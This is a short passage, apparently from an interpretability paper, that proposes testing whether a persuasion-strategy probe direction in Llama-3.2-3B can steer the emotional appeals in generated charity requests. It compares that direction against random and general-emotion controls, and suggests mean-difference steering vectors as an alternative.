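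A direct test would add the strategy probe's emotion-minus-credibility direction to Llama-3.2-3B's activations while the model writes requests for charity donations. People who didn't know which messages were steered would label the persuasion strategies in them. For comparison, researchers could steer with random directions and with an emotion direction taken from non-persuasive text. If the strategy direction produced more emotional appeals than the general emotion direction, without making the text less fluent, it would be controlling something more specific than tone.

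Researchers should also try steering with the difference between the average activations for the two appeals. A probe's weights partly cancel out irrelevant variation, which helps classification but may make them a poor choice of vector to add to the model's activations. Frising and Balcells found a similar gap between detecting extraversion and steering it.
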